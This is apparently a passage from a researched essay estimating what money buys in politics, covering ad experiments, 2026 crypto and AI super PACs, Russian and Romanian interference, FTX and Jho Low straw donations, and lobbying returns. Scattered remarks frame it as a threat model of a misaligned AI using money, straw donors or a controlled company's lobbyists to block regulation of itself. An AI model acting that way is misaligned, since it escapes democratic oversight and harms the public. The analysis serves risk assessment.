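Later work on advertising found effects that were very small but probably not zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 political advertisements to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the effect varied little with who had paid for the advertisement or who was watching. In the 2020 presidential race, Broockman and Kalla found that information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew much better.

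Money does more to raise turnout. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some voters a letter that listed who in their neighbourhood had voted in past elections and promised an update after the primary. Turnout rose from 30 to 38 per cent. At $1 a letter, an extra vote would cost about $12, much less than the payments to voters described earlier. But the sender can't choose whom these people vote for, and a candidate who signed such a letter would annoy many of them. Enos and Fowler (2018) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns together raised turnout by 7 or 8 points in the states they fought over hardest. Much of the effect on the result cancelled out because both parties were doing it.

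In the largest experiment so far, a progressive group spent $8.9 million in 2020 on eight months of online advertisements against Trump, aimed at two million voters in five closely fought states. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found no effect on overall turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people leaning towards Trump. If the two groups were equal in size, the advertisements shifted the margin by about 7,000 votes at a cost of nearly $1,300 per vote, close to the $1,400 estimated for Shor's transfers.

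Biden won the three closest states that year by a total of about 43,000 votes. At the same rate, that many votes would have cost about $55 million, a small sum for the presidency. A campaign would probably have had to spend more, because nobody knew beforehand where those votes would be needed, and each vote gets more expensive once the most easily persuaded voters have been won over.

### Where money counts for more

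Party loyalty is probably the main reason for the zero effect in general elections. A leaflet is unlikely to change the mind of a voter who already knows which party they want. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in referendum campaigns. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising from 2000 to 2018 had much larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Low turnout also makes spending more effective, because a few thousand votes can then decide the race.

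A primary in a safe district is therefore the most attractive race to spend money on, because the winner will almost certainly enter Congress. In 2026 Leading the Future, a committee funded by AI investors, spent $1.1 million on two such primaries in Georgia, and both its candidates won (Axios, *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*, 2026). At $550,000 a seat, the 218 seats needed for a House majority would cost about $120 million.

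That sum is misleading because a committee can choose to back candidates who would have won anyway, and who therefore don't owe it their seats. Trump had already endorsed Jessica Steinmann, whom Leading the Future helped with $500,000 in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The figure also holds only if nobody notices one buyer spending in 218 districts and funds the other side.

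### The industry committees of 2026

Candidates for Congress had spent about $3.2 billion on the 2026 midterm elections by late October, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Advertisers spent more than $12 billion on political ads of all kinds, according to data from the tracking firm AdImpact reported in Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). The figures overlap because candidates buy ads. It was the first midterm in which advertisers spent more than in a presidential cycle.

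Two industries tried to use this system to choose who would regulate them. They spent through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The cryptocurrency industry had needed new political allies since 2022, when FTX, an exchange whose founder had made political donations with customers' money, collapsed. The industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, became the model for the AI industry. Crypto spent roughly half a billion dollars on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026).

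AI donors were divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI committees spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Crypto committees spent more than $170 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

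| Contest in 2026 | Committee spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Crypto: $64 million against Sherrod Brown and for Jon Husted | Brown won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Crypto: $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Osborn lost |
| Illinois, Senate (Democratic primary) | Crypto: $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| Kentucky, Senate (Republican primary) | Crypto: nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Barr won |
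| New York, 12th District (Democratic primary) | AI: $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | AI: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | Crypto: $1.9 million for Bryan Steil and against Mitchell Berman | Berman won |

Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, hardly better than chance. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

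Crypto committees did better in primaries than in general elections, as the experiments suggest they would. By White's count, about $31 million of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries backed winners, compared with $13.5 million of about $83 million in competitive general elections. This is weak evidence that spending works better in primaries, because most of the general-election money backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won Congress.

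Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate races in Ohio are a crude version of Levitt's test. In 2024 crypto committees spent about $40 million against him, and he lost by less than four points while Trump won the state by eleven. Fairshake took credit for the defeat. In 2026 the committees spent $64 million against him, and he won. He faced a different opponent the second time, Husted, but the national mood had probably changed more than the committees' campaign against him.

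The fight over Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, attracted $21 million to $27 million, depending on which groups one counts. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but Lasher promised to regulate AI in much the same way as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either company.

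After that the AI committees became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Public First's side spent $600,000 in Colorado against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million. Stan quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

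### Whether legislators changed course

The committees' main purpose may be to influence other politicians rather than to win elections. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that they are partly sending those politicians a signal. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that after Brown's defeat in 2024, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". If members of Congress believed him, Fairshake could influence hundreds of them while spending against only a few, much like the outsider in Dal Bó's model who never has to pay the large bribes.

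In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Fairshake's network had spent about $10 million in 2024 to help each of two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, and both voted for the law. So did several Democrats who had not been on the ballot that year. They may have feared that the network would spend against them next, or they may have liked the bill, which the president also supported.

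In September 2026 the Senate blocked the industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act, although Fairshake still had a lot of money and the election was only weeks away. Fear of the committees did not win over the Democrats who opposed the bill. Brown's return probably weakened the threat further by making it less believable, and the committees have to spend more when people doubt that the threat works.

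### The Internet Research Agency

Foreign governments may not legally spend money on American elections, so any that do have to hide it. The best-documented attempt was by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin. Its employees posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 election.

American prosecutors obtained some of its accounts. In a 2018 complaint against the project's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, they put its proposed budget for January 2016 to June 2018 at more than $35 million, or about $1.2 million a month. The budget covered work aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. The American share is not public. If it was a quarter of the total, the agency spent about $3 million on American audiences in the ten months before the 2016 election.

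The much lower figure that people often give, $100,000, covers only the roughly 3,500 advertisements the agency bought on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. It spent $46,000 of this before the election, while the Clinton and Trump campaigns together spent $81 million on Facebook. Advertisements were a small part of the agency's work. By July 2016 it had more than 80 employees writing for American audiences, and they mostly wrote posts that it did not pay Facebook to promote. Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have received at least one of these posts.

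The employees built pages about race, religion, immigration and gun rights, some of which gained hundreds of thousands of followers. They opened payment accounts under stolen American identities and charged real businesses $25 to $50 for promotional posts. They also recruited Americans who didn't know whom they were dealing with. In May 2016 they used one page to call a protest against Islam outside a mosque in Houston and another to call a counter-protest at the same time. People came to both. Senator Richard Burr put the cost of promoting the two events at about $200. That was very little for a street confrontation, but it gave the agency no control over anyone in office.

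Eady and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to measure the effect on voters. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the election and worked out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's feed. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of this exposure, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were very likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. People with more exposure did not change their opinions or votes measurably more than people with less.

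The study has serious limits. It covers only Twitter, although the agency reached far more people on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones they read, and exposure wasn't random. A sample of 1,500 is also too small to detect a very small effect. An ordinary poll of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, while Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. The finding makes a large effect through Twitter unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one that was still big enough to matter in a race that close.

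It also leaves out the other Russian operation of 2016, in which military intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic Party and had them published. American newspapers and broadcasters covered the emails for weeks, so the officers reached a large audience without having to build or pay for one.

### What great powers gain by intervening

In the broadest study of foreign help, the political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 national elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side, about one in nine of those he examined. The United States intervened in 81 of them. Levin estimates that interventions raised the favoured side's vote by about three percentage points on average, enough to decide many close elections.

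About two-thirds of the interventions were secret, but the open ones worked better. In an open intervention, a government might promise a trade deal or threaten to cut off aid if the wrong party won, as American officials did in Italy in 1948. The three-point effect is therefore a poor guide to what cash alone can do. Great powers also tend to choose promising cases, as they do with coups. In elections, these are cases where a local party wants their help and can tell them how to use it. Levin adjusts for the economy and other influences on the vote, but this can't fully remove the effect of that choice.

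### Romania, 2024

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in Romania's presidential election with 23 per cent. He had declared no campaign spending. Ten days later the president released intelligence reports describing a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. According to the reports, about 25,000 accounts had become very active two weeks before the vote, and the Romanian businessman Bogdan Peșchir had paid $381,000 in a month to users who promoted Georgescu.

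That money almost certainly didn't bring him half of his 2.1 million votes. If it had, each would have cost 36 cents, thousands of times less than Shor's network paid per vote in Moldova. The true spending is unknown, and many voters already wanted such a candidate. In November, Georgescu and another nationalist, George Simion, received 37 per cent between them. When Romanians voted again in May 2025, without Georgescu on the ballot, Simion alone received 41 per cent in the first round. Anger at the authorities may have added to his vote, but TikTok payments seem unlikely to have created most of it.

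The constitutional court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting. The judges found that the hidden financing and social media manipulation had made the contest unfair. They relied heavily on the intelligence reports, which contained little direct proof that Russia was behind the campaign. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

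Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the governing National Liberal Party. The party said it had paid for a general appeal to voters and that someone had used it to help Georgescu. Police detained Peșchir in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters, which he denied. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to use a mercenary leader's men to stir up violence after the annulment. They also described a Russian campaign of online manipulation, but the charges mainly concerned events after the vote.

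The election authorities had barred Georgescu from the rerun in March. Simion lost the second round to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by 46 per cent to 54. Whoever paid for Georgescu's campaign helped bring him within one round of the presidency, but the result was annulled within two weeks because the payments became public.

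## FTX and political donations made with stolen money

Sam Bankman-Fried hid the source of his US political donations for about a year. Whoever paid for Georgescu's campaign spent much less and kept the payments secret for a few weeks. When Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, hardly anyone in Washington had heard of him. By 2022 he was one of the country's largest political donors and knew many of the people who would decide how to regulate his industry. Much of the money he donated belonged to FTX's customers. A misaligned AI might similarly have a sudden fortune, no political history and no right to the money it was spending.

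### How customers' money reached campaigns

FTX's customers often sent their dollars to bank accounts that belonged to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also controlled. Alameda could draw on the exchange almost without limit, and it spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2023) describes how some of this money became political donations. Alameda sent money to the personal accounts of Bankman-Fried and two executives, who quickly passed it on to campaigns. Alameda recorded the transfers as loans or expenses, but nobody paid interest and there was no sign that anyone repaid them.

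The two executives were straw donors, people who give to a campaign in their own name with someone else's money. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave to the left, and Ryan Salame, who helped run its Bahamian subsidiary, gave to Republicans. Salame told a confidant that no Republican would speak to a donor who gave to Democrats, and vice versa. He wrote that the aim was to "weed out" opponents of crypto in both parties.

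Neither man necessarily knew or supported the candidates he funded. In 2022 a consultant asked Singh to give at least $1 million to a committee that supported gay and transgender candidates. Singh was uncomfortable about giving in his own name but did so. Shortly before the election, Bankman-Fried had an employee change the donor's name on a $107,000 gift to New York's Democrats from Bankman-Fried's to Singh's.

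FTX's executives gave more than $71 million in the two years before the 2022 midterms, according to campaign records cited by Roll Call. Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million in his own name, mostly to Democrats. About $24 million was in Salame's name and $8 million in Singh's. But an internal Alameda spreadsheet listed over $100 million in political contributions. The other $30 million or so may have gone to nonprofit groups, which can spend on politics without naming their donors. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried said he had given about equally to both parties and had kept the Republican money "dark", as Schwartz (2023) reported. His claim roughly fits these figures if most of the other $30 million went to Republicans, but nobody seems to have published a full account.

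Prosecutors have given two figures for the illegal donations. Salame pleaded guilty to charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Information* that cover more than 300 unlawful contributions worth tens of millions of dollars. In later memos to the judge, prosecutors called the whole $100 million illegal. The lower figure is safer to cite because Salame admitted to it.

### The rules this broke

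American law would have let Bankman-Fried give unlimited amounts of his own money to super PACs. In 2022, an individual could give a candidate at most $2,900 for the primary and $2,900 for the general election. Companies may give to super PACs but not to candidates. Nobody may give in another person's name, and campaigns must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The gifts to candidates were illegal corporate contributions because the money was Alameda's. In dozens of cases, the straw donors also let Bankman-Fried exceed the limit on contributions to a candidate he had already given to. The campaigns then listed the straw donors in their reports, which misled the FEC about where the money came from.

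Most of the spending could have been lawful if Bankman-Fried had spent his own money under his own name. The straw donors mainly gave him secrecy, but they also put him at risk. Days before the midterms, Singh wrote that he was worried about the "maybe 80m" in donations and other spending that had gone through his bank account, all of which he owed to Alameda on paper. He proposed a backdated deal to cancel the debt, but FTX collapsed before they could complete it. Singh later testified against Bankman-Fried.

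Salame also broke the donation limits to support his partner, Michelle Bond, in her campaign for Congress. After giving the maximum, he sent her hundreds of thousands of dollars more, which she moved straight into the campaign's account. More than $200,000 of this arrived after she had lost the primary, to help with her debts. Prosecutors charged Bond in August 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### What the donations bought

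Access to politicians was cheap. One in three members of Congress received money directly from FTX's leaders, according to a count by the news site CoinDesk cited in Fortune (2023). Giving that many members, about 180, the $5,800 maximum would have cost about $1 million. Salame acknowledged that his much larger donations got him meetings with Senate and House leaders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024).

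Bankman-Fried testified before committees of both chambers of Congress, but his donations may have had little to do with his being there. At a House hearing in December 2021 he sat beside executives from five other crypto companies, and FTX was large enough to deserve an invitation. The chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, later told senators that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months. The meetings were about FTX's application to handle its customers' trades in a new way, which the CFTC had not approved when FTX failed.

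FTX came closest to changing national policy with a bill that Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced in August 2022. It would have given the CFTC authority over trading in bitcoin and similar assets. Bankman-Fried lobbied for it, and critics in the industry feared that a later draft would shut out competitors that run on software without a company in charge. He had donated to both senators, but they also led the committee that oversees the CFTC, so they had their own reasons to want to expand its power. The bill never reached a vote.

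Bankman-Fried also wanted the government to spend far more on preventing pandemics. Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by his brother Gabriel, asked Congress for $30 billion. Congress approved nothing close to that, even while the family still had its money and reputation.

The most money spent on a single race went to the May 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's new sixth congressional district. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on pandemics and never held office. House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership, spent about $1 million more on him, although it rarely takes sides in an open primary. Bankman-Fried gave that committee $6 million the same spring. Other candidates jointly protested, and Flynn's wealthy backer became a major issue in the race.

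Flynn came second with about 18 per cent, half the share of the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. He received about 13,000 votes, so Protect Our Future spent roughly $800 per vote. Flynn had been almost unknown, and the advertising probably won him many of those votes, but it also gave his opponents something to campaign against. Nobody has shown that the $6 million influenced House Majority PAC's decision, but if it did, a party committee was easier to win over than the district's voters.

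In *Going Infinite* (2023), Michael Lewis reports that Bankman-Fried also looked into paying Donald Trump not to run for president again, and that Bankman-Fried's team heard a figure of $5 billion. That is about 50 times what FTX's leaders spent on politics. Bankman-Fried was not sure that the figure came from Trump, and no payment followed. Even if it did come from Trump, it was an asking price that nobody tested.

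In *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice also accused Bankman-Fried of paying Chinese officials $150 million in bribes. Chinese authorities had frozen Alameda accounts holding about $1 billion, and released them after the first payments. No jury ruled on this charge, but if the account is right, Alameda recovered several times what it paid. The officials could unfreeze the accounts themselves, whereas a senator who liked Bankman-Fried still needed dozens of colleagues to agree.

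### The collapse and what outlasted it

On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX stopped withdrawals on about 8 November, the day of the midterm elections, and filed for bankruptcy three days later. Its founder was already facing criminal charges when the candidates FTX had helped to elect took office in January.

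A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Prosecutors then dropped a planned second trial that would have included the campaign finance charges (Fortune, 2024), so he has no conviction for the donations themselves, though the jury did hear about them as one use of the stolen money. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that Kaplan thought the donations were meant to raise Bankman-Fried's own profile and influence, and that he called Bankman-Fried's support for crypto regulation "an act".

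Salame was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison, more than prosecutors had asked for, although the sentence also covered running an unlicensed money-transfer business. Singh, who pleaded guilty and cooperated, served no prison time.

FTX's bankruptcy managers asked politicians and committees to return the donations they had received. CoinDesk (2024) reported that 251 candidates had given back more than $3 million by March 2024. That is about $12,000 each and 3 per cent of the total donated. FTX's customers recovered far more from its investments than from returned donations. Many campaigns and super PACs had already spent the money on advertising, and returning it afterwards could not change the election results.

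Bankman-Fried's influence disappeared much faster than the money. Politicians who had welcomed him now had a reason to avoid him, and his support became a liability for the Stabenow–Boozman bill. Some of the candidates he had backed were in Congress, but he had no way to make them do anything for him, and helping him would have done them more political harm than ignoring him.

Bankman-Fried has not obtained a pardon or overturned his conviction. In June 2026 he applied for a type of presidential pardon available only after a sentence is served, according to *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn 'Captain Ahab' Judge* (Hoffman, 2026). Trump had told the *New York Times* in January that he did not intend to pardon him. The week Bankman-Fried applied, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, sentence and forfeiture. Its ruling, *United States of America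 v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, describes the evidence against him as overwhelming.

### Jho Low and the 2012 election

Ten years before FTX collapsed, the Malaysian financier Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, secretly put money into Barack Obama's re-election campaign. Prosecutors accuse Low of helping to loot billions of dollars from 1MDB, Malaysia's state development fund. As a foreigner, he could not legally donate to an American campaign, so he paid Prakazrel "Pras" Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees. Michel passed some of the money to about 20 straw donors, who gave it to the campaign in their own names.

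Michel testified that Low paid him $20 million to get a photograph with Obama (Fortune, 2023). According to Michel's 2019 indictment, about $865,000 went to the straw donors and a little over $1 million to an independent committee, so only about a tenth of Low's money reached the election. Michel's lawyers argued that Low had acted out of vanity and wanted no change in policy (Malay Mail, 2025). That may well be true of 2012, and if so, the $20 million is a poor guide to the price of influence, since few buyers would pay that much for a photograph.

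In 2017, when the Justice Department was trying to seize assets bought with 1MDB's money, Low paid Michel to organise a secret lobbying campaign to end the investigation. Michel received more than $120 million from Low in all. He brought in Elliott Broidy, a major Republican fundraiser, and a draft agreement included a $75 million fee if the department dropped the matter within 180 days. The department continued the investigation and charged Low in 2018. Broidy pleaded guilty to illegal lobbying in 2020, and Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

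A jury convicted Michel in April 2023 on ten counts, including some for lobbying for China and tampering with witnesses. A judge ordered him to forfeit $64.9 million and in November 2025 sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Rapper Michel Gets 14 Years for Illegally Aiding 1MDB's Jho Low* (2025). Low is still a fugitive.

Low's donations went unpunished for seven years and FTX's for about one, and neither buyer obtained the policy he wanted in that time. In both cases, the theft led investigators to the donations. Nobody had charged FTX's executives over a contribution before customers asked for their deposits back. There may be similar undiscovered schemes funded with honestly earned money. An AI with a lawful income could avoid the weakness that exposed these two schemes, but it would still need people to put their names on its donations. Singh became a witness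 for the prosecution, and prosecutors said Michel had texted his straw donors to pressure them, Fortune (2023) reported.

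## What lobbying and lawful contributions buy

Bankman-Fried's donations got him meetings but hardly any policy. However, he was active in Washington for only about two years, and much of what he did there was illegal. Companies that lobby openly for decades with their own money might well do better. American law doesn't limit what a client may spend on lobbyists if the spending is reported. A misaligned AI with practical control of a company could hire lobbyists in the company's name.

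### Tullock's puzzle today

Federal lobbying cost $5.08 billion in 2025, the first year it passed $5 billion, according to *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* (Sullivan and Ngo, 2026). Bloomberg Government puts the total at about $5.3 billion. An exact count is difficult because lobbying firms and their clients both file reports (Washington Examiner, *The New Golden Age of lobbying*).

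The federal government spent about $7 trillion that year, so lobbying came to roughly seven cents for every $100 of federal spending. Political advertising in the 2026 midterm cycle, at about $6 billion a year, adds another nine cents. In 2000, campaign money came to seven or eight cents per $100. The two campaign totals don't cover quite the same things, but Tullock's puzzle clearly remains.

Comparing these sums with the budget understates what is at stake, because a law can make an industry rich without the government spending anything. American sugar policy, for example, keeps prices high, so consumers pay the growers. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a member's vote on a 1985 farm bill. The industry won by 267 votes to 146. Stratmann calculated that it would have lost by 203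 to 210 without its donations. At $3,000 each, the 64 extra votes cost $192,000, though four of them, costing $12,000, would have been enough to win. The policy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that influence is generally this cheap. If donations were mainly investments, rather than a way of taking part in politics, they should grow as the government grows, but campaign spending showed no trend as a share of national income between 1976 and 2000. The researchers also studied 94 top executives of large companies, who had far more to gain from government than most people but gave 0.05 per cent of their pay to politics, about the same as the share of national income that went to campaigns.

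Most earlier studies of donations and votes in Congress had trouble separating cause from effect. Business groups give to members who already agree with them, so donations and votes would be correlated even if the money did nothing. Ansolabehere and his co-authors therefore ran their own test, using the 0-to-100 scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994.

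After adjusting only for party and the politics of the district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points in a legislator's score, while Republicans scored more than 30 points higher than Democrats. The effect of the money almost disappeared after adjusting for everything constant about a district, and disappeared completely when each legislator was compared only with their own record in other years.

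This last comparison is the most convincing, but it can't detect a lasting arrangement. If a company gives a member $5,000 at every election and the member always votes its way, neither the money nor the votes change, so the method shows no effect. Recorded votes also come only at the end of the process. Most bills never get out of committee, and a lobbyist may care much more about the wording of one clause than about the final vote.

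### What a dollar of lobbying returns

In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of at most 5.25 per cent, instead of the usual 35. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies that had lobbied for the tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent doing so. *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (mjperry, 2009) gives the totals as $283 million spent and $62 billion saved. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

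The calculation credits lobbying with the entire saving, as if the law had no chance without it. If lobbying raises a law's chance of passing by *d*, the law is worth *V* to the companies and they spend *C*, the expected return per dollar is

*dV* / *C*.

The $220 figure assumes that *d* is 1, or 100 percentage points. If the lobbying added ten points, the expected return was $22 per dollar. The lobbying would have paid for itself by adding less than half a point. Companies that hadn't lobbied could use the tax break too, so no company's saving came from its own spending alone.

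*Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. It found about $32 in tax savings per extra dollar of lobbying, nearly ten times less than earlier estimates, but it too studied a law that had passed. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure.

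In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), the economist Karam Kang followed 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007 and 2008. To avoid studying only winners, Kang included proposals that no committee took seriously, and tracked each proposal even when it moved between bills. For example, a tax credit for solar energy failed in an energy bill and then became law in the bank bailout. Only 45 of the 538 proposals passed. Energy companies and their associations spent $608 million on lobbying in those two years, but on average this spending changed a proposal's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points.

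The table gives Kang's estimates of the most that one group could achieve if nobody else lobbied.

| Spending on one proposal | Largest increase in its chances (points) | Largest reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
| $3 million | 0.05 | 1.2 |

Lobbying was still profitable, because the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to each group. It was worth about $800 million to the coal group, so a change of 0.09 percentage points in the proposal's chances would be worth $720,000, and the group spent about $290,000 on each proposal it lobbied on. Kang puts the average profit across the four groups of energy companies at 137 to 152 per cent.

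Kang could not observe what the proposals were worth or how much each group spent on each one. The estimates of both come from a model that assumes groups keep spending until an extra dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit, which comes close to assuming that lobbying is profitable. Some independent evidence supports the values. In 27 cases the proposal specified a sum of public money, averaging $736 million, close to the model's $770 million for proposals aimed at renewable energy. Kang also warns that lobbyists may influence which proposals reach Congress, and the estimates leave that out.

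### Stopping a law and passing one

In Kang's table, money does much more to stop a proposal than to help it pass. The estimate for $3 million of opposition is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, and the gap between opposing and supporting money may disappear in a different version of the model. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because a new law has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages.

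A study of the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, found the same pattern. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose from the bill by looking at how its share price moved in 2009 and 2010 as the bill's odds changed in betting markets. They then compared these estimates with the companies' lobbying. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Lobbying overall cut the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, according to emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, a University of Chicago page on Rode's research, gives an average return to companies of more than 400 per cent.

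Thirteen points is a large effect, and Kang's model can't explain it. The model implies that opponents would have had to spend more than $18 billion to achieve it, even under the assumptions most favourable to them, while total federal lobbying was about $3.5 billion in 2009. Estimates from hundreds of minor proposals evidently don't apply to a famous bill that divided American industry.

An AI that only needed to stop Congress from acting against it would therefore have an easier task than one that needed a new law. It would also have allies, since any strict rule on AI would cost some companies money.

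### Access to members of Congress

Donations may also buy a chance to make one's case. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House members, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its supporters from their districts, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The researchers put offices with similar records into groups of three and randomly chose one from each group. The email to that office called the visitors "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other offices called them "local constituents".

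When the office knew about the donations, the member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent when it did not. Any senior official took part in 18.8 per cent of cases when the office knew and 5.5 per cent when it did not. The total number of meetings hardly differed, so donors mainly got to see more senior people.

Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, although the first comparison rests on eight offices out of 64 against three out of 127. The emails didn't describe anyone as a donor to that particular member, and a large donor to the member would probably get a better reception. A member may also help someone who has given nothing yet, in the hope of a donation or to stop the money going to an opponent. Kalla and Broockman argue that research on donations often misses this kind of influence. They compare such research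 to judging the importance of guns in robberies only by the guns that robbers fire.

It is unclear whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine members, the same proportion of each group, became sponsors of the bill during the study, and some of them had never answered the emails.

Local governments may behave differently. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public records requests in a similar experiment with municipalities in five states, and found no evidence that donors had better access. But officials must legally answer such requests, and the staff who handle them don't usually have to run for office. Members of Congress, by contrast, have very little time and can choose whom to give it to.

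### Why high returns don't make big changes cheap

The cheap successes came under similar conditions. Few voters knew about the 2004 tax break, for example, its cost was spread over all taxpayers, and many members of Congress already wanted lower taxes on business. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators do what they already want, by supplying research, draft text and advice on tactics. If they are right, the money pays for work that a busy office can't do itself, and the member doesn't have to be bribed or persuaded. A lobbyist would then be of little use to a client who wanted something the member opposed.

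High returns also come mainly from the size of the prize. An energy company that gains a tenth of a percentage point on a proposal worth $800 million has done well, but it will still almost certainly lose. Someone who needs one particular law to pass can't live with those odds, and improving them gets expensive quickly. In Kang's model, if a proposal has no chance of its own and only one group lobbies for it, spending *s* dollars gives it a chance of

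*βs*^*γ* / (1 + *βs*^*γ*),

where *β* is about 0.0000067 and *γ* about 0.29. With such a low *γ*, doubling a small effect takes about 11 times as much money. Raising the chance from zero to 0.05 per cent costs $3 million, raising it to 0.1 per cent costs over $30 million, and raising it to 1 per cent costs about $100 billion. The last figure is far outside anything in the data, and nobody should treat it as a real price. It does show how a buyer could earn a good return on the first few hundred thousand dollars and still be unable to buy the law.

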